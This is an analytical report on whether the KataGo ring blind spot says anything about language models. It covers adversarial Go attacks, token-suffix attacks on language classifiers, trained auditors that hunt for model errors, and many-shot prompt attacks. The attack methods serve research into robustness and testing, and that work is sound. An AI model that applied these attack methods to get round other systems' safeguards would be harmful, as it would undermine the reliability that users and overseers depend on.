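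A model that reasons in writing can also work through a rule that is hard for its network to apply in one go. Zhou and Riis suggest giving game-playing agents something similar, such as the ability to write out a calculation before they move. This would directly address the Nim programs' difficulty with parity. It would help less with a mistake that nothing prompts the model to check for, because the model would have to detect that the usual rule didn't apply.

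But broad data can't cover every combination of circumstances. If we described requests to a model using 1,000 features, there would be about 41 billion ways to choose four features. Most of these combinations would be unremarkable, and a model that had learned the separate parts well could handle combinations it had never seen. But KataGo's training games were full of stones, liberties, captures and small rings, and it still went wrong when these came together in a large ring. A system's reliability depends on how well it generalises from the cases it has seen, and broad data makes good generalisation more likely without guaranteeing it.

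Later training can narrow the data again. In reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks, a model learns from its own attempts, as KataGo does. Training can't reward an approach the model never tries or correct its mistakes in situations that never come up. The tasks also come mainly from a few subjects, such as mathematics and coding. The comparison with self-play is only partial, because the model starts with everything it learned from text, and developers can add any task they can grade. Adding tasks makes it easy to repair a known weakness, but developers could also do this for KataGo by adding positions to its self-play.

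To find out how much broad training helps, researchers could repair a language model's known failures, as KataGo's developers did with rings, and then measure how much effort it takes to find new ones. They would also have to ask each question several times to tell blind spots from random mistakes. If a model's mistakes were random and it had a 97 per cent chance of being right on each attempt, it would answer a question correctly five times in a row 86 per cent of the time. The results would suggest a blind spot only if the model kept failing the same questions, for example by getting 3 per cent of them wrong all five times and the rest right all five times.

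## Comparisons across network size, architecture and search

Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters as Go engines. Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, and their count roughly indicates how much a network can store. If KataGo misjudges rings of stones because its network is too small to store the correct rule, its failure is weak evidence about much larger systems.

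### The size gap in numbers

Tseng and colleagues list 46.6 million parameters for the KataGo network that lost to the original ring adversary, but only 26.4 million for the stronger networks from December 2023 and May 2024.

KataGo's developers have since added larger networks. KataGo's training site names each one by its number of blocks (groups of layers) and channels (the numbers that the network keeps for each point on the board). Parameters grow roughly in proportion to the blocks and to the square of the channels. The networks with 26.4 million parameters have 18 blocks and 384 channels, and one added in April 2026 has 40 blocks of the same type and 768 channels. Its size should therefore be about

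26.4 million × (40 / 18) × (768 / 384)² ≈ 235 million

The strongest current network is a transformer with 11 blocks and 768 channels. It is probably no larger, though that depends on what each block contains. Leela Chess Zero's networks are roughly similar in size.

*Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* gives parameter counts of 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, and 1.6 trillion for a model from its competitor DeepSeek. Both have downloadable weights, as does Trinity Large, a mid-sized model described in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026).

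| Network | Date | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original ring adversary | 2022 | 1 million |
| KataGo, 18 blocks | 2023–24 | 26 million |
| KataGo, 40 blocks | 2022 | 47 million |
| KataGo, 40 wider blocks | April 2026 | About 235 million (estimate) |
| Trinity Large | January 2026 | 400 billion |
| DeepSeek's model | By July 2026 | 1.6 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion |

Kimi K3 has about 12,000 times as many parameters as the largest KataGo network in the table. But Kimi K3 and Trinity Large are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. Trinity Large uses 13 billion at a time, about 55 times the KataGo network's total.

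A Go engine can store much less than a language model, but the gap in computation is smaller. A convolutional network applies most of its parameters at each of the board's 361 points, so KataGo's 2022 network does about 46.6 million × 361 ≈ 17 billion multiplications to evaluate one position. Trinity Large does roughly 13 billion per token. In a 4,096-visit search, KataGo can repeat its evaluation thousands of times before choosing a move.

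### What a network could do with more room

An exact rule for counting liberties needs more network capacity than KataGo's apparent shortcut of passing running totals from stone to stone. One such rule gives every stone a different number. Each stone then repeatedly takes the lowest number among its connected neighbours until the whole group shares one number, and the network counts each empty point beside that group once. Unlike a running total, the lowest number doesn't grow as it passes around a ring of stones. But this method takes many steps for a long group, and the network has to store the numbers along with its other information about the position. A larger network could hold both this rule and the shortcut.

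If the training games contain no large rings, the rule and the shortcut give the same answers throughout training, so learning the rule brings no advantage, even for a network large enough to represent it. A larger network would gain more from using its extra capacity to improve its predictions in ordinary games.

The training games do contain some rings, however, so a larger network might still help. KataGo's current training run had produced about 106 million games by late 2026. David Wu estimates that rings matter in fewer than one ordinary game in a thousand, which could still be up to 100,000 games. If larger networks learn more from each example, one might learn to handle rings from games from which KataGo learned very little.

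A more general argument for larger networks is that fitting the training data smoothly may take many more parameters than fitting it at all. "Smoothly" means that a small change in the input never causes a large change in the output. Smoothness would help an image classifier resist a little added noise, but it is less useful in Go, where a single extra stone can turn a safe group into a dead one.

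### A transformer engine with the same weakness

In a podcast interview that Go Magic adapted, Wu said that one of KataGo's first improvements was a simple way for the network to gather information from the whole board within a single layer, instead of only passing it between neighbouring points. This made KataGo much stronger, but it still misjudged rings of stones.

Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional layers with a vision transformer, a type of network originally designed for images. It divides the board into two-by-two patches, and at every layer each patch can use information directly from every other patch. The team increased the number of layers from four to eight and then to 16, and the final network has 29.2 million parameters. It learned only from games between transformers, so it could not have copied the blind spot from a convolutional engine.

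Training the transformer took 563 V100-days, about 1.4 per cent of the compute used for KataGo's May 2024 network. It was weaker than KataGo with the same amount of search. The team estimated its rating from games against several KataGo networks. The estimate was 3,863 at 32,768 visits a move, just below the highest rating any human had reached (3,877), and 3,974 at 65,536 visits. The transformer won two of its three games against professionals. These results put it at around the level of the best humans, with a much smaller margin over them than KataGo has.

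Convolution isn't necessary for the weakness. The original ring adversary won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, although it had trained only against convolutional KataGo networks. After more training against the transformer, a new version won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits. A human expert could also reproduce the attack.

The extra training for this attack took 409 V100-days, or 73 per cent of the compute used to train the transformer. Including the original adversary's training, the total was nearly five times the transformer's. These ratios are high largely because the transformer's training was so short. The result is good evidence that the blind spot exists in a different architecture, but it doesn't show that an attacker starting from nothing could find it with a small fraction of the target's training compute.

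The weakness also grew as the transformer improved. When the team moved from 8 million parameters to 29 million, the larger network started with random weights and was briefly less vulnerable to the ring attacks, but the weakness soon returned as it learned. A small convolutional network that the team trained for comparison developed the weakness at a lower level of play, which suggests that transformers may be slightly more robust at a given strength.

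The transformer lost to the adversary even on a 13-by-13 board, and it misjudged a ring that the researchers built by hand on an 11-by-11 board. If the problem were that 16 layers are too few to analyse a large ring, the transformer should have done much better on these small boards, where there is less to keep track of. Tseng and colleagues conclude that slightly more depth would probably not help, but they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would.

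*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that in one game against a professional, the transformer misplayed the "flying dagger", a complicated corner opening that earlier engines had also got wrong. KataGo's developers had corrected this weakness with hand-made training positions, but the transformer was not trained on them. A single game is weak evidence, but it fits the view that networks trained by self-play can share blind spots even when their architectures differ.

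None of this tests a much larger network. The transformer is smaller than the KataGo network that lost to the original adversary. KataGo had released a larger 28-block network by May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues didn't attack it because their software would have needed more work. That network has about 73 million parameters by the same formula as above, which is still tiny by the standards of language models.

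Transformers have become much better at board games since then. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) reports that, without search, its transformer was 270 rating points stronger than its best convolutional network, despite having fewer parameters. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer design that gained Leela more than 100 points. According to KataGo's site, KataGo's new transformers are probably still weaker than they should be because of training problems. These reports all concern ordinary playing strength, so they don't show how the new networks would fare against an opponent trained to beat them.

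### Language models of different sizes

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about size. The team attacked models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The Pythia models they tested, research models trained on the same public text, ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models, from a more capable family, ranged from 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

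The researchers trained the models to classify text because this task has clear right answers. The models had to recognise spam, judge whether a film review was positive, and rate responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the Pythia models had two further tasks, checking whether two passwords matched and whether one word was longer than another. In the main attack, a program added ten tokens (short pieces of text) to the end of an input and repeatedly changed them to push the model towards the wrong answer. This required access to the model's internal calculations. The team counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the original text correctly, so that weaker models didn't look less robust just because they made more mistakes.

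Larger models were often, but not always, harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. But on spam it succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Larger Pythia models seemed no harder to fool when comparing word lengths. The larger Qwen models did somewhat better on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

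Howe and colleagues also tested whether Qwen models would refuse harmful requests, and the larger models were consistently more robust. Unlike most of the classifiers, the Qwen models had already received safety training. The team thinks larger models learned more from it, which would fit their results from adversarial training.

In each round of that training, the researchers added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool, then trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally robust, but more computation in total, because each example took more computation to process. The training also didn't widen any lead in robustness that larger models started with.

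In a later test, size helped Pythia language models generalise to a slightly different attack, but not to a very different one. This resembles KataGo's trouble with new kinds of ring. The models had trained against attacks that added tokens at the end of the text, and the researchers then moved the tokens elsewhere. With the tokens 90 per cent of the way through, the larger models kept most of their protection and the smaller ones kept less. With the tokens at the beginning, no model reliably kept its protection.

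Howe and colleagues then compared the costs of attack and defence. On the Pythia spam task, their results follow a pattern that can be written roughly as

A = k · Dˢ

where *D* is the compute spent on adversarial training, *A* is the compute an attacker needs to succeed 2 per cent of the time, and *k* and *s* depend on the model. For every size they studied, *s* was less than 1. If it were 0.8, for example, doubling the defender's compute would raise the attacker's costs by a factor of only 2^0.8, or about 1.7. An attacker who also doubled their compute would gain ground.

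But *k* was higher for larger models, so the same amount of defence made attacking them take more compute. If this continued, defence could eventually take less compute than attack. That is a long extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion parameters, and the attacker did better still with kinds of attack the model hadn't trained against. On the other hand, the attacker in these experiments had to find new tokens for each input, while the defender trained the model once. An attacker with many targets would have to repeat the search for each one, whereas a Go player can reuse the ring attack without any new search.

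These experiments somewhat support the idea that larger networks learn more from rare examples, but they give little reason to expect size to help when the relevant examples are missing. They also used deliberately altered text, which differs from an unusual but legitimate case such as a ring of stones in Go. Most of the classifiers weren't superhuman, so the results are evidence about the effect of size but not about how often superhuman systems have exploits.

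### Search and written reasoning

Search should make an engine safer than a language model that answers immediately. The rules of Go determine exactly which position follows each move, so the engine can examine a move's consequences before choosing it. This works well when the consequences appear soon, which is probably why extra search helps so much against the gift attack, where KataGo's mistake does its damage within a few moves. However, a short search sometimes replaces a correct first choice with a wrong one in chess endgames where the right answer is known.

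Tseng and colleagues compared how much extra search helps an engine against ring attacks and in ordinary play. They gave the engine increasing amounts of search and measured how quickly its results improved against an adversary and against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. The strongest adversaries held up better than the copy, so the engine needed more search to overcome an otherwise weak player who knew the attack than to overcome the copy.

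KataGo's losses at high visits show how large this difference can be. The adversary aimed at the May 2024 network won 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536. KataGo therefore gained about 150 Elo points from four doublings of search, or 37 per doubling. In ordinary play, a doubling of speed is worth about 150 to 250 points, according to an estimate on KataGo's site. With gains that large, the adversary would have won only 1 to 9 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Extra search probably helps less at such high settings, but even at 100 points per doubling the adversary would have won only 23 per cent.

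The adversaries usually used 600 visits a move, and some of their best results came against engines using only 512. The extra search doesn't fully explain their wins, because three of these adversaries still won between 13 and 29 per cent of their games against engines using 512 visits when they didn't search at all.

Attackers may also be able to avoid most of the extra compute needed to train against a target that searches more. The ninth-round adversary trained only against engines using up to 512 visits, but its attack still worked at 65,536 visits. Other adversaries with similar training failed at high visit counts.

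Search also has a limitation that written reasoning might avoid. KataGo's search combines the same two outputs, a policy and a value, from many positions. It can't represent the idea that a ring is an unusual shape that needs careful counting, or that an opponent who plays terribly but won't resign may be planning something.

A language model can instead replace one difficult judgement with several easier ones. It might write that the group forms a loop, list the stones, and count each liberty once, or it might write a short program to do the counting. But it first has to detect that there may be a problem, using the same network that might make the mistake. Unless it uses a program or another outside check, it also has no equivalent of the rules of Go to show where a wrong step leads.

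Written reasoning can also give an attacker more opportunities, because the model may reason about text that the attacker supplied. Howe and colleagues cite evidence that filling a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour can get a model to misbehave, and that such attacks often work better on larger models that can read more text. A Go opponent can't do anything comparable, because it can only place stones and can't insert an argument into KataGo's search.

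Howe and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zaremba and colleagues suggesting that giving models more computation for reasoning when they answer can reliably improve their robustness. Extra search also made KataGo more robust on average, but it did not remove the blind spot. Longer reasoning should help least when the model misreads an image or an ambiguous instruction, because each later step may rely on the same misreading.

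Researchers could check this much as in the Go comparison, by giving a language model more and more time to reason and measuring its errors on ordinary questions and on questions where they suspect a blind spot. If doubling the reasoning time halved the errors on ordinary questions but removed only a tenth of those on the suspected blind spots, the model would have a problem much like KataGo's.

### How to test the effect of size

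Researchers have directly tested the effects of architecture and search on the ring weakness, and neither a transformer nor a large amount of search removed it. Howe and colleagues tested the effect of size on language models, but only up to 14 billion parameters and mostly on simple classification tasks. The idea that a much larger Go network would learn the exact rule is still only an argument. So is the idea that a language model would notice something odd where an engine wouldn't.

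An attack on KataGo's current transformers would be useful, but it couldn't isolate the effect of size. Those networks also differ in architecture and training from the ones that Tseng and colleagues attacked, and they have had more time to learn from ring positions.

A better experiment would train Go networks with 30 million, 300 million and 3 billion parameters on the same games, all from before KataGo's developers added rings. The network that lost to the original adversary had learned from about 2.9 billion positions. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each point on the board, so one pass through those positions would take the largest network about 2 × 10²² operations. If a V100 can sustain 40 trillion operations a second, that is around 5,500 V100-days, much less than the 41,511 used for KataGo's May 2024 network, mainly because the experiment would reuse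 existing games.

The researchers would first measure how often each network misjudges a fixed set of rings, which requires no adversary. They would then train a new adversary against each network with the same budget. Larger networks would be stronger in ordinary play, so the smaller ones would need extra search to make the comparison fair. Finally, they would add the same small number of ring positions to each network's training and test each network on kinds of ring it had not seen.

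Howe and colleagues' results suggest an explanation between too little network capacity and too little training pressure, because the larger networks still misjudge rings at first but need fewer examples to recover. If capacity were the problem, the largest network should judge rings much better from the start, and if training pressure were the problem, all three networks should fail until they see more rings.

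KataGo itself played the training games. If neither side tried to capture surrounded rings in those games, the networks may wrongly learn that such rings are safe. The researchers could check for this by training each network further on games it plays against itself. If even the network with 3 billion parameters kept losing to new ring attacks, it would be much harder to dismiss KataGo's weakness as a problem of small networks.

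## Contests between weak attackers and strong models

An attacker can be weaker than its target in several ways. It may have less general skill, use less computing power in training, spend less time computing each move, or have less information about its opponent. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beat KataGo. It was weaker than KataGo in skill, training and time per move, but it had far more information about its opponent.

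| Sense of "weaker" | Adversary | KataGo | Weaker side |
|---|---|---|---|
| General skill | Loses to amateurs | Beats professionals | Adversary |
| Training compute | 2,223 V100-days | At least 15,881 V100-days | Adversary |
| Thinking time | 600 visits a move | Up to 10 million visits a move | Adversary |
| Knowledge of the opponent | About a million games against KataGo, and its network's outputs for any position | None | KataGo |

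Wang and colleagues tracked training and thinking time because an attacker with no limit on either could win by playing better Go, rather than by finding an exploit, if it trained a copy of KataGo for longer or let it search more deeply. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, their adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits of its own, and more search didn't help, so it wasn't winning by looking further ahead.

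The figure for the adversary's training compute slightly understates what the attack required. It excludes the compute used to create KataGo, even though the adversary used KataGo's network to predict replies and practised against its older versions. Someone who had to build a comparable practice partner would need far more compute.

Knowledge of the target made up for the adversary's other weaknesses. Kellin Pelrine learned the ring attack from the adversary's games, which shows that once a long search has found an attack, people with far fewer resources can use it.

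### Trained attackers and general ones

The main contrary evidence comes from language models. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 600 attacker-target pairs and found that attacks succeed far less often once the target is more capable than the attacker.

This need not conflict with the Go result, because the language models were general-purpose systems with at most 25 tries at each task, whereas the Go adversary spent about a million games learning to beat one frozen opponent. If an untrained attacker finds a weakness once in 10,000 tries on average, it has a 0.25 per cent chance of finding it in 25 tries. It would find the weakness about 100 times in a million tries, and if it learned from each success, it would soon succeed much more often.

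General attackers also do badly in Go. If researchers had tested KataGo only against ordinary players of varying strength, with 25 games each, they would have concluded that weak players can't beat strong engines. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a weak model trained specifically to attack might not fit their pattern.

The two results would conflict only if long training against a single target helped an attacker much less with language models than with Go engines. That is possible, because an attacker has more things to try with a language model and gets less clear feedback.

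### What a matched experiment would look like

To settle this, researchers could use a harmless task with answers that a program can check, such as counting objects in computer-drawn pictures. The attacker would design the pictures, and it would score a point whenever the target miscounted. Researchers would need several frozen targets of increasing capability, and several attackers from the same range. Each attacker would face each target under three conditions:

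- with no training and 25 tries;
- after training against that target, with a budget of perhaps 1 per cent of the target's own training compute, and then 25 new tries;
- after the same amount of training against a different target, and then 25 new tries.

The third condition would separate the effect of knowing a particular target from the effect of general practice at finding errors. The researchers would also measure how often each target miscounts ordinary pictures, so that they don't credit an attacker with errors the target would have made anyway.

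Researchers could plot each attacker's success against the gap in capability between attacker and target. If untrained attackers failed as the gap widened but trained ones kept succeeding, special training could make up for an attacker's lack of skill in language models, as it does in Go. If both declined equally fast, the gap itself would matter, and KataGo's defeat would be a poor guide to language models. Each attacker's training budget should be a fixed share of the target's training compute, because otherwise the strongest targets would face attackers with relatively little training.

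### Small models trained as auditors

In *Differences That Matter*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran something close to part of this experiment. They trained an auditor, a model with 4 billion parameters, to find errors in models that answer questions about pictures. The auditor could write a new question, describe a new picture for an image generator to draw, or request changes to an existing picture. They rewarded it when the target model's answer differed from the answer a group of other models agreed on.

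One study compared an auditor trained to find a model's failures with the same system before training, which had only written instructions to look for them. Each produced 20,000 questions for a target with 3 billion parameters. Two stronger models checked the answers, and people settled the cases where those models disagreed. The untrained system exposed a real error in 21.4 per cent of its attempts and the trained auditor in 91.1 per cent. The two had much the same general skill, so this is good evidence that training against a target can matter a great deal, and that tests with untrained attackers can badly underestimate how often a model fails.

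Liu and colleagues' audit of a 3-billion-parameter model is weaker evidence about small attackers and strong targets, because the auditor was slightly larger than the model. But they also audited a related model with 28 billion parameters, seven times the auditor's size. Although the larger model had scored much higher on ordinary tests, it was worse than the smaller one at counting, recognising colours and avoiding claims about things that weren't there. Small edits to objects irrelevant to the question sometimes changed the larger model's answer while the smaller one stayed correct.

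The method assumes that the target is rarely right when all the other models are wrong. This is reasonable for a model of middling ability, but it would fail for one better than every available reference model. The auditor would then earn rewards for finding questions where the target was right and the other models were wrong. The Go adversary did not have this problem, because the rules of Go determine the winner and a weak player can learn from the result without understanding it.

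An attacker can also avoid the problem by planting an error in the question. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, a 2026 study, used Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's lighter models, to write questions about real events with one detail wrong, such as who was involved or when something happened. A chatbot could pass by rejecting the false detail or by giving the true facts anyway. Four leading models had answered between 88 and 96 per cent of normal questions correctly, but accuracy on the altered questions fell as low as about 20 per cent. The lighter model didn't need better information about the news than its targets had, because it had introduced the errors itself.

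### Easy questions that strong models get wrong

People can still find perceptual errors in strong models without any training of this kind. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting tangled loops, with five questions of each kind. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent. The best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, got nine of the 85 questions right, and Claude Fable 5 got three. However, a model that fails nearly a whole category of tasks is simply bad at them, so these results are weak evidence about blind spots in systems that are superhuman at their task.

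*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a closer parallel. The team wrote questions that seemed easy for people and kept those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. Four people then attempted each question without tools, and the team kept only those that at least three solved. After further checks, 136 questions remained. The team added three variations of each, such as different names or a changed layout, for a total of 544 questions.

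The team gave the test to 18 models, 16 of which came out after the team had finished writing it. The top five answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when a question counted as correct only if the model answered all four versions correctly, four times each.

Individual people got 90.8 per cent of the original questions right, so the best models beat the average person even on questions chosen because people find them easy and models don't. GPT-6.2 Astra, the top model, got 97.8 per cent right on a single try, and its chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries was 97.9 per cent. It therefore got about 11 of the 544 questions wrong nearly every time, which is what we would expect from blind spots rather than random slips. Some of the 11 may have faulty answer keys, but an AI judge that reviewed the wrong answers of all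 18 models thought only 3 per cent of those answers might be defensible.

Models from different companies also shared some failures. In one group of four versions of a spatial question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three combined. A person who finds an error in one model may therefore have found it in many, although the team deliberately chose questions that models tend to get wrong.

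Extra thinking time helped the models much less with some questions than with others. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, the share of mathematical and rule-following questions it answered reliably rose from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent, but the share of visual questions rose only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent. Longer thinking by the target therefore does little to stop a tester from finding perceptual errors, just as the ring attack still worked when KataGo searched more.

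### Recognising an error

A tester who provokes a failure still has to recognise it. That is easy when the task is counting the mugs in a picture, but checking a long argument can take nearly as much skill as writing it. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians mark 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that three leading models of the time had written to olympiad-level problems. The marking took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes a step, even though the markers had official solutions. People typically needed only about a minute to solve one of the picture questions in *Humanity's First Exam*.

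Weaker models did this marking badly because they approved nearly everything. Judging by its scores, Llama 3.3 70B caught only about one wrong step in ten. The smaller gpt-oss-20B was much better at deciding whether a solution contained any error. Its average accuracy on sound and flawed solutions was 84 per cent, against 90 per cent for GPT-5. But it scored only 46 per cent at identifying the first wrong step.

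Pandit and colleagues also had the three leading models grade their own solutions. Each model generally graded a larger share of steps accurately than it had got right, which the team takes as a hopeful sign that a checker needn't be as capable as the model it checks. But this is a low bar, because a model that approved every step without reading it would grade exactly as many steps accurately as it had got right.

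A model's errors also become harder to notice as the model improves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that one checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68 per cent of the wrong mathematical answers from a weak model but only 17 per cent of those from a strong one. Weak models often contradicted themselves, whereas strong models tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. A more capable checker helped very little on hard problems.

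In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), both human readers and model checkers found missing steps harder to detect than contradictions or invented facts. Readers can find a contradiction in the text itself, but to notice an omission they have to know what should have been there.

### Human testers as models improve

People and models find different things difficult, which is the best reason for optimism about human testing. Kelly and colleagues compared people's and models' accuracy across 19 kinds of question and found a correlation of −0.64, so the kinds that people found easiest tended to be hardest for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, but did well at counting objects and reading text in pictures, where models did badly. Testers therefore don't have to be better than a model overall, as long as they can spot mistakes that the model misses.

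Testers can also use a trained AI auditor to search through far more cases than a person could. People can then examine the failures it finds and try the same weakness on other systems, as Pelrine did in Go. Years of heavy use hadn't exposed KataGo's blind spot, so testers may need such an auditor to find some weaknesses at all.

Unaided testing is already becoming less productive. The weakest of the 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* failed about one question in three, and the strongest failed about one in 45. If testers used only questions like these, they would need around 15 times as many to find the same number of failures in the strongest model as in the weakest. The real increase could be larger, because each question had already made an earlier model fail, or smaller if testers adapted their questions to the new model. Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human testers will become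 less effective as models overtake them.

That forecast seems right for people who write a few questions from scratch and judge the answers themselves. It is less convincing for people who can study a frozen copy of the model, train an auditor against it and choose tasks with checkable answers. Recognizing failures is harder, because people can't use an auditor to identify which of a superhuman model's unusual answers are wrong when no program can check them.

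Developers who report the results of such tests should therefore state how many tries the attackers made, how much they had trained against that particular model, and how testers decided whether an answer was wrong. Even if skilled people find no serious errors after 25 tries each, the model may still have a weakness that a trained attacker could exploit almost every time.

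## Whether blind spots appear in ordinary use

Most people who use an AI system aren't trying to make it fail, and even heavy, varied use can leave a serious weakness undiscovered for years. The Go engines KataGo and Leela Zero both misjudge large rings of stones, and KataGo also tends to pass too early. KataGo has been free to download since 2019 and Leela Zero since 2017. Amateurs played them on public servers, and professionals studied with them. Yet nobody seems to have exploited either weakness until 2022, when researchers trained programs to look for flaws.

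### Why public play missed the Go exploits

Gleave and colleagues suggest that the passing exploit lasted so long because it works only under computer scoring rules. Someone might have found it much earlier if it had worked in games between people and engines.

A ring of stones seldom decides a game between people. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, David Wu noted that when a notable case comes up in a top professional game, it usually makes the Go news. People also ordinarily have no reason to attempt the attack, because it is bad play against an opponent who counts liberties correctly.

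A rough calculation shows how rarely KataGo would have lost a public game to this weakness. Suppose that a large ring matters in one game in a thousand (Wu's upper estimate), that the ring belongs to the engine half the time, and that one opponent in 20 then captures it. The engine would lose this way once in 40,000 games, or about once a year for a bot that played 100 games a day. Someone would then have to distinguish that loss from those caused by weak settings or a dropped connection. The one-in-20 figure is a guess, but such losses would be rare for any plausible value.

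Strong players may also have trusted the engine's judgement too much to test it. Yangcheng Evening News, reporting on Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo in July 2026, explains that when an engine leaves an unsettled group alone, its opponent is almost certain that the engine has a reply ready. KataGo's failure to defend a threatened ring would have looked the same to an opponent.

Shin, the world's top player, was preparing for a match with a large prize, and his approach was to avoid fights in which a misjudged group decides the game. In the second game he chose the flying dagger opening to fill up the board and leave KataGo less room to catch up. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) describes a deciding game with no fierce fighting in the middle, which Shin won by 11.5 points. Neither report mentions the ring attack, and KataGo had been training on ring positions for more than three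 years by then, so the match doesn't show whether the attack would still have worked.

Ordinary play exposed other weaknesses, such as the engines' trouble with ladders and the flying dagger, which developers then repaired. Ladders are very common, and the flying dagger was a popular opening. Public use seems fairly good at exposing failures in situations that people often reach, but poor at exposing others.

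### Ke Jie on playing dumb

In August 2026 Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles, told viewers of a livestream that people can now beat the best engines by pretending to be stupid. Sanyan Caijing's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式：“装弱智”* (2026) reports his account that researchers set very weak programs against strong ones, and then found that people could win the same way. According to Ke, the player makes messy moves, the engine follows along, and its position slowly collapses, even if it started with nine free stones. Ke, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said he would certainly have won if he had known about the bug then.

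Ke's post is testimony without game records or win rates, and he doesn't say which version of which engine he meant. The weak program and the nine stones match the published ring attack so closely that he was probably repeating that result rather than describing a second discovery. His remark about AlphaGo is plausible, because other engines trained in much the same way misjudge rings, but DeepMind never released the program, so nobody outside the company can test it. "Playing dumb" is a misleading summary, because the researchers' crude scripts, which made odd moves without a plan, did badly against KataGo once it searched even a little.

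We learn more from Ke's remarks about how engines look to an expert. He once called AlphaGo too perfect to have any flaws, and said he would have little confidence against it even with three free stones. Few people were better placed to notice a weakness, but playing the engine had convinced him it had none.

### Other game agents that met the public

Players found exploits much faster in Dota 2, a battle game. In August 2017 an OpenAI bot beat leading professionals in one-on-one games, and OpenAI then let people at the tournament play against it. The company reported that some won by luring the bot's computer-controlled soldiers into chasing them around the map, which left the bot's tower undefended. A game took only a few minutes and ended in an obvious win or loss, and anyone who saw the trick work could copy it.

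OpenAI Five, a later program for the full five-a-side game, was open to the public for four days in April 2019. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and lost 42 games to 29 different teams, so 13 of the losses were to teams that had already beaten it. Those teams may have found an exploit or may just have been very good. People had only four days to study the program.

DeepMind's AlphaStar played the strategy game StarCraft II on a public ladder in 2019, where it ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. Its opponents had agreed to possible matches against it but weren't told when they were playing it. The ladder tested its ordinary strength fairly but was poorly suited to finding exploits, because nobody could study AlphaStar over several games and plan against it. DeepMind had searched for exploits during training instead. Straka and colleagues note that AlphaStar trained in a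 league that included "exploiters", programs that looked for weaknesses in the other players.

The best public record comes from Straka and colleagues' agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which each player tries to find and capture the other's hidden base. They collected all 173,776 ranked games that 14,616 players played on the game's two-player ladder between 8 April and 8 June 2026. The agent played 1,147 of these, winning 946 and losing 201. It used the same frozen network throughout, so a trick that worked once would probably have kept working.

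If an opponent had found something like the ring attack, it should show up in the results. A player with a trick that works nine times in ten would almost certainly win at least six games out of ten. Twenty-four opponents played the agent ten times or more, and none won half their games. The best record was nine wins in 21. The two strongest humans didn't improve with practice. One, known as shimatetsu, won 17 of 42 games in the two months and then one of eight up to late September. The other, Mithraaaa, won 65 of 249 and then two of seven.

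This is decent evidence that no regular opponent had a reliable exploit during those months, but weak evidence that none exists. The adversary that beat KataGo played about a million training games, nearly a thousand times as many as all the ladder players combined played against this agent. An exploit that someone discovered late or used only a few times could also be hidden among the 201 losses, because the published results sort them by opponent and not by how the agent lost.

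The developers could look for a blind spot in the agent's past games. Every replay is public, their simulator reproduces the games exactly, and the agent's network estimates its chance of winning on each turn. They could pick out the losses in which this estimate stayed high until just before the end, as KataGo's did in the ring games, and check whether the same thing kept happening. Some would be false alarms, because in a game with hidden information even a perfect player can lose suddenly to an army it couldn't see. The developers could then test any suspicious plan by replaying it against the agent a few hundred times.

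### The arithmetic of exposure

Language models are used on a larger scale than game engines. A widely used model may answer a billion requests a day, far more than anyone can test beforehand. The table uses Jones and colleagues' formula to compare the chance of at least one failure in a test of 10,000 requests with the chance in a day of use, assuming that every request carries the same risk.

| Failure rate | Chance that the test reveals it | Failures a day in a billion uses |
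|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 10 |

A failure that occurs once in a million requests has about a 99 per cent chance of being missed by a test of 10,000 requests, yet at a billion requests a day it would happen about a thousand times daily. Testers would need about three million requests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once. If a system passes all 10,000 requests, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow up to about 300,000 failures a day at the same level of use.

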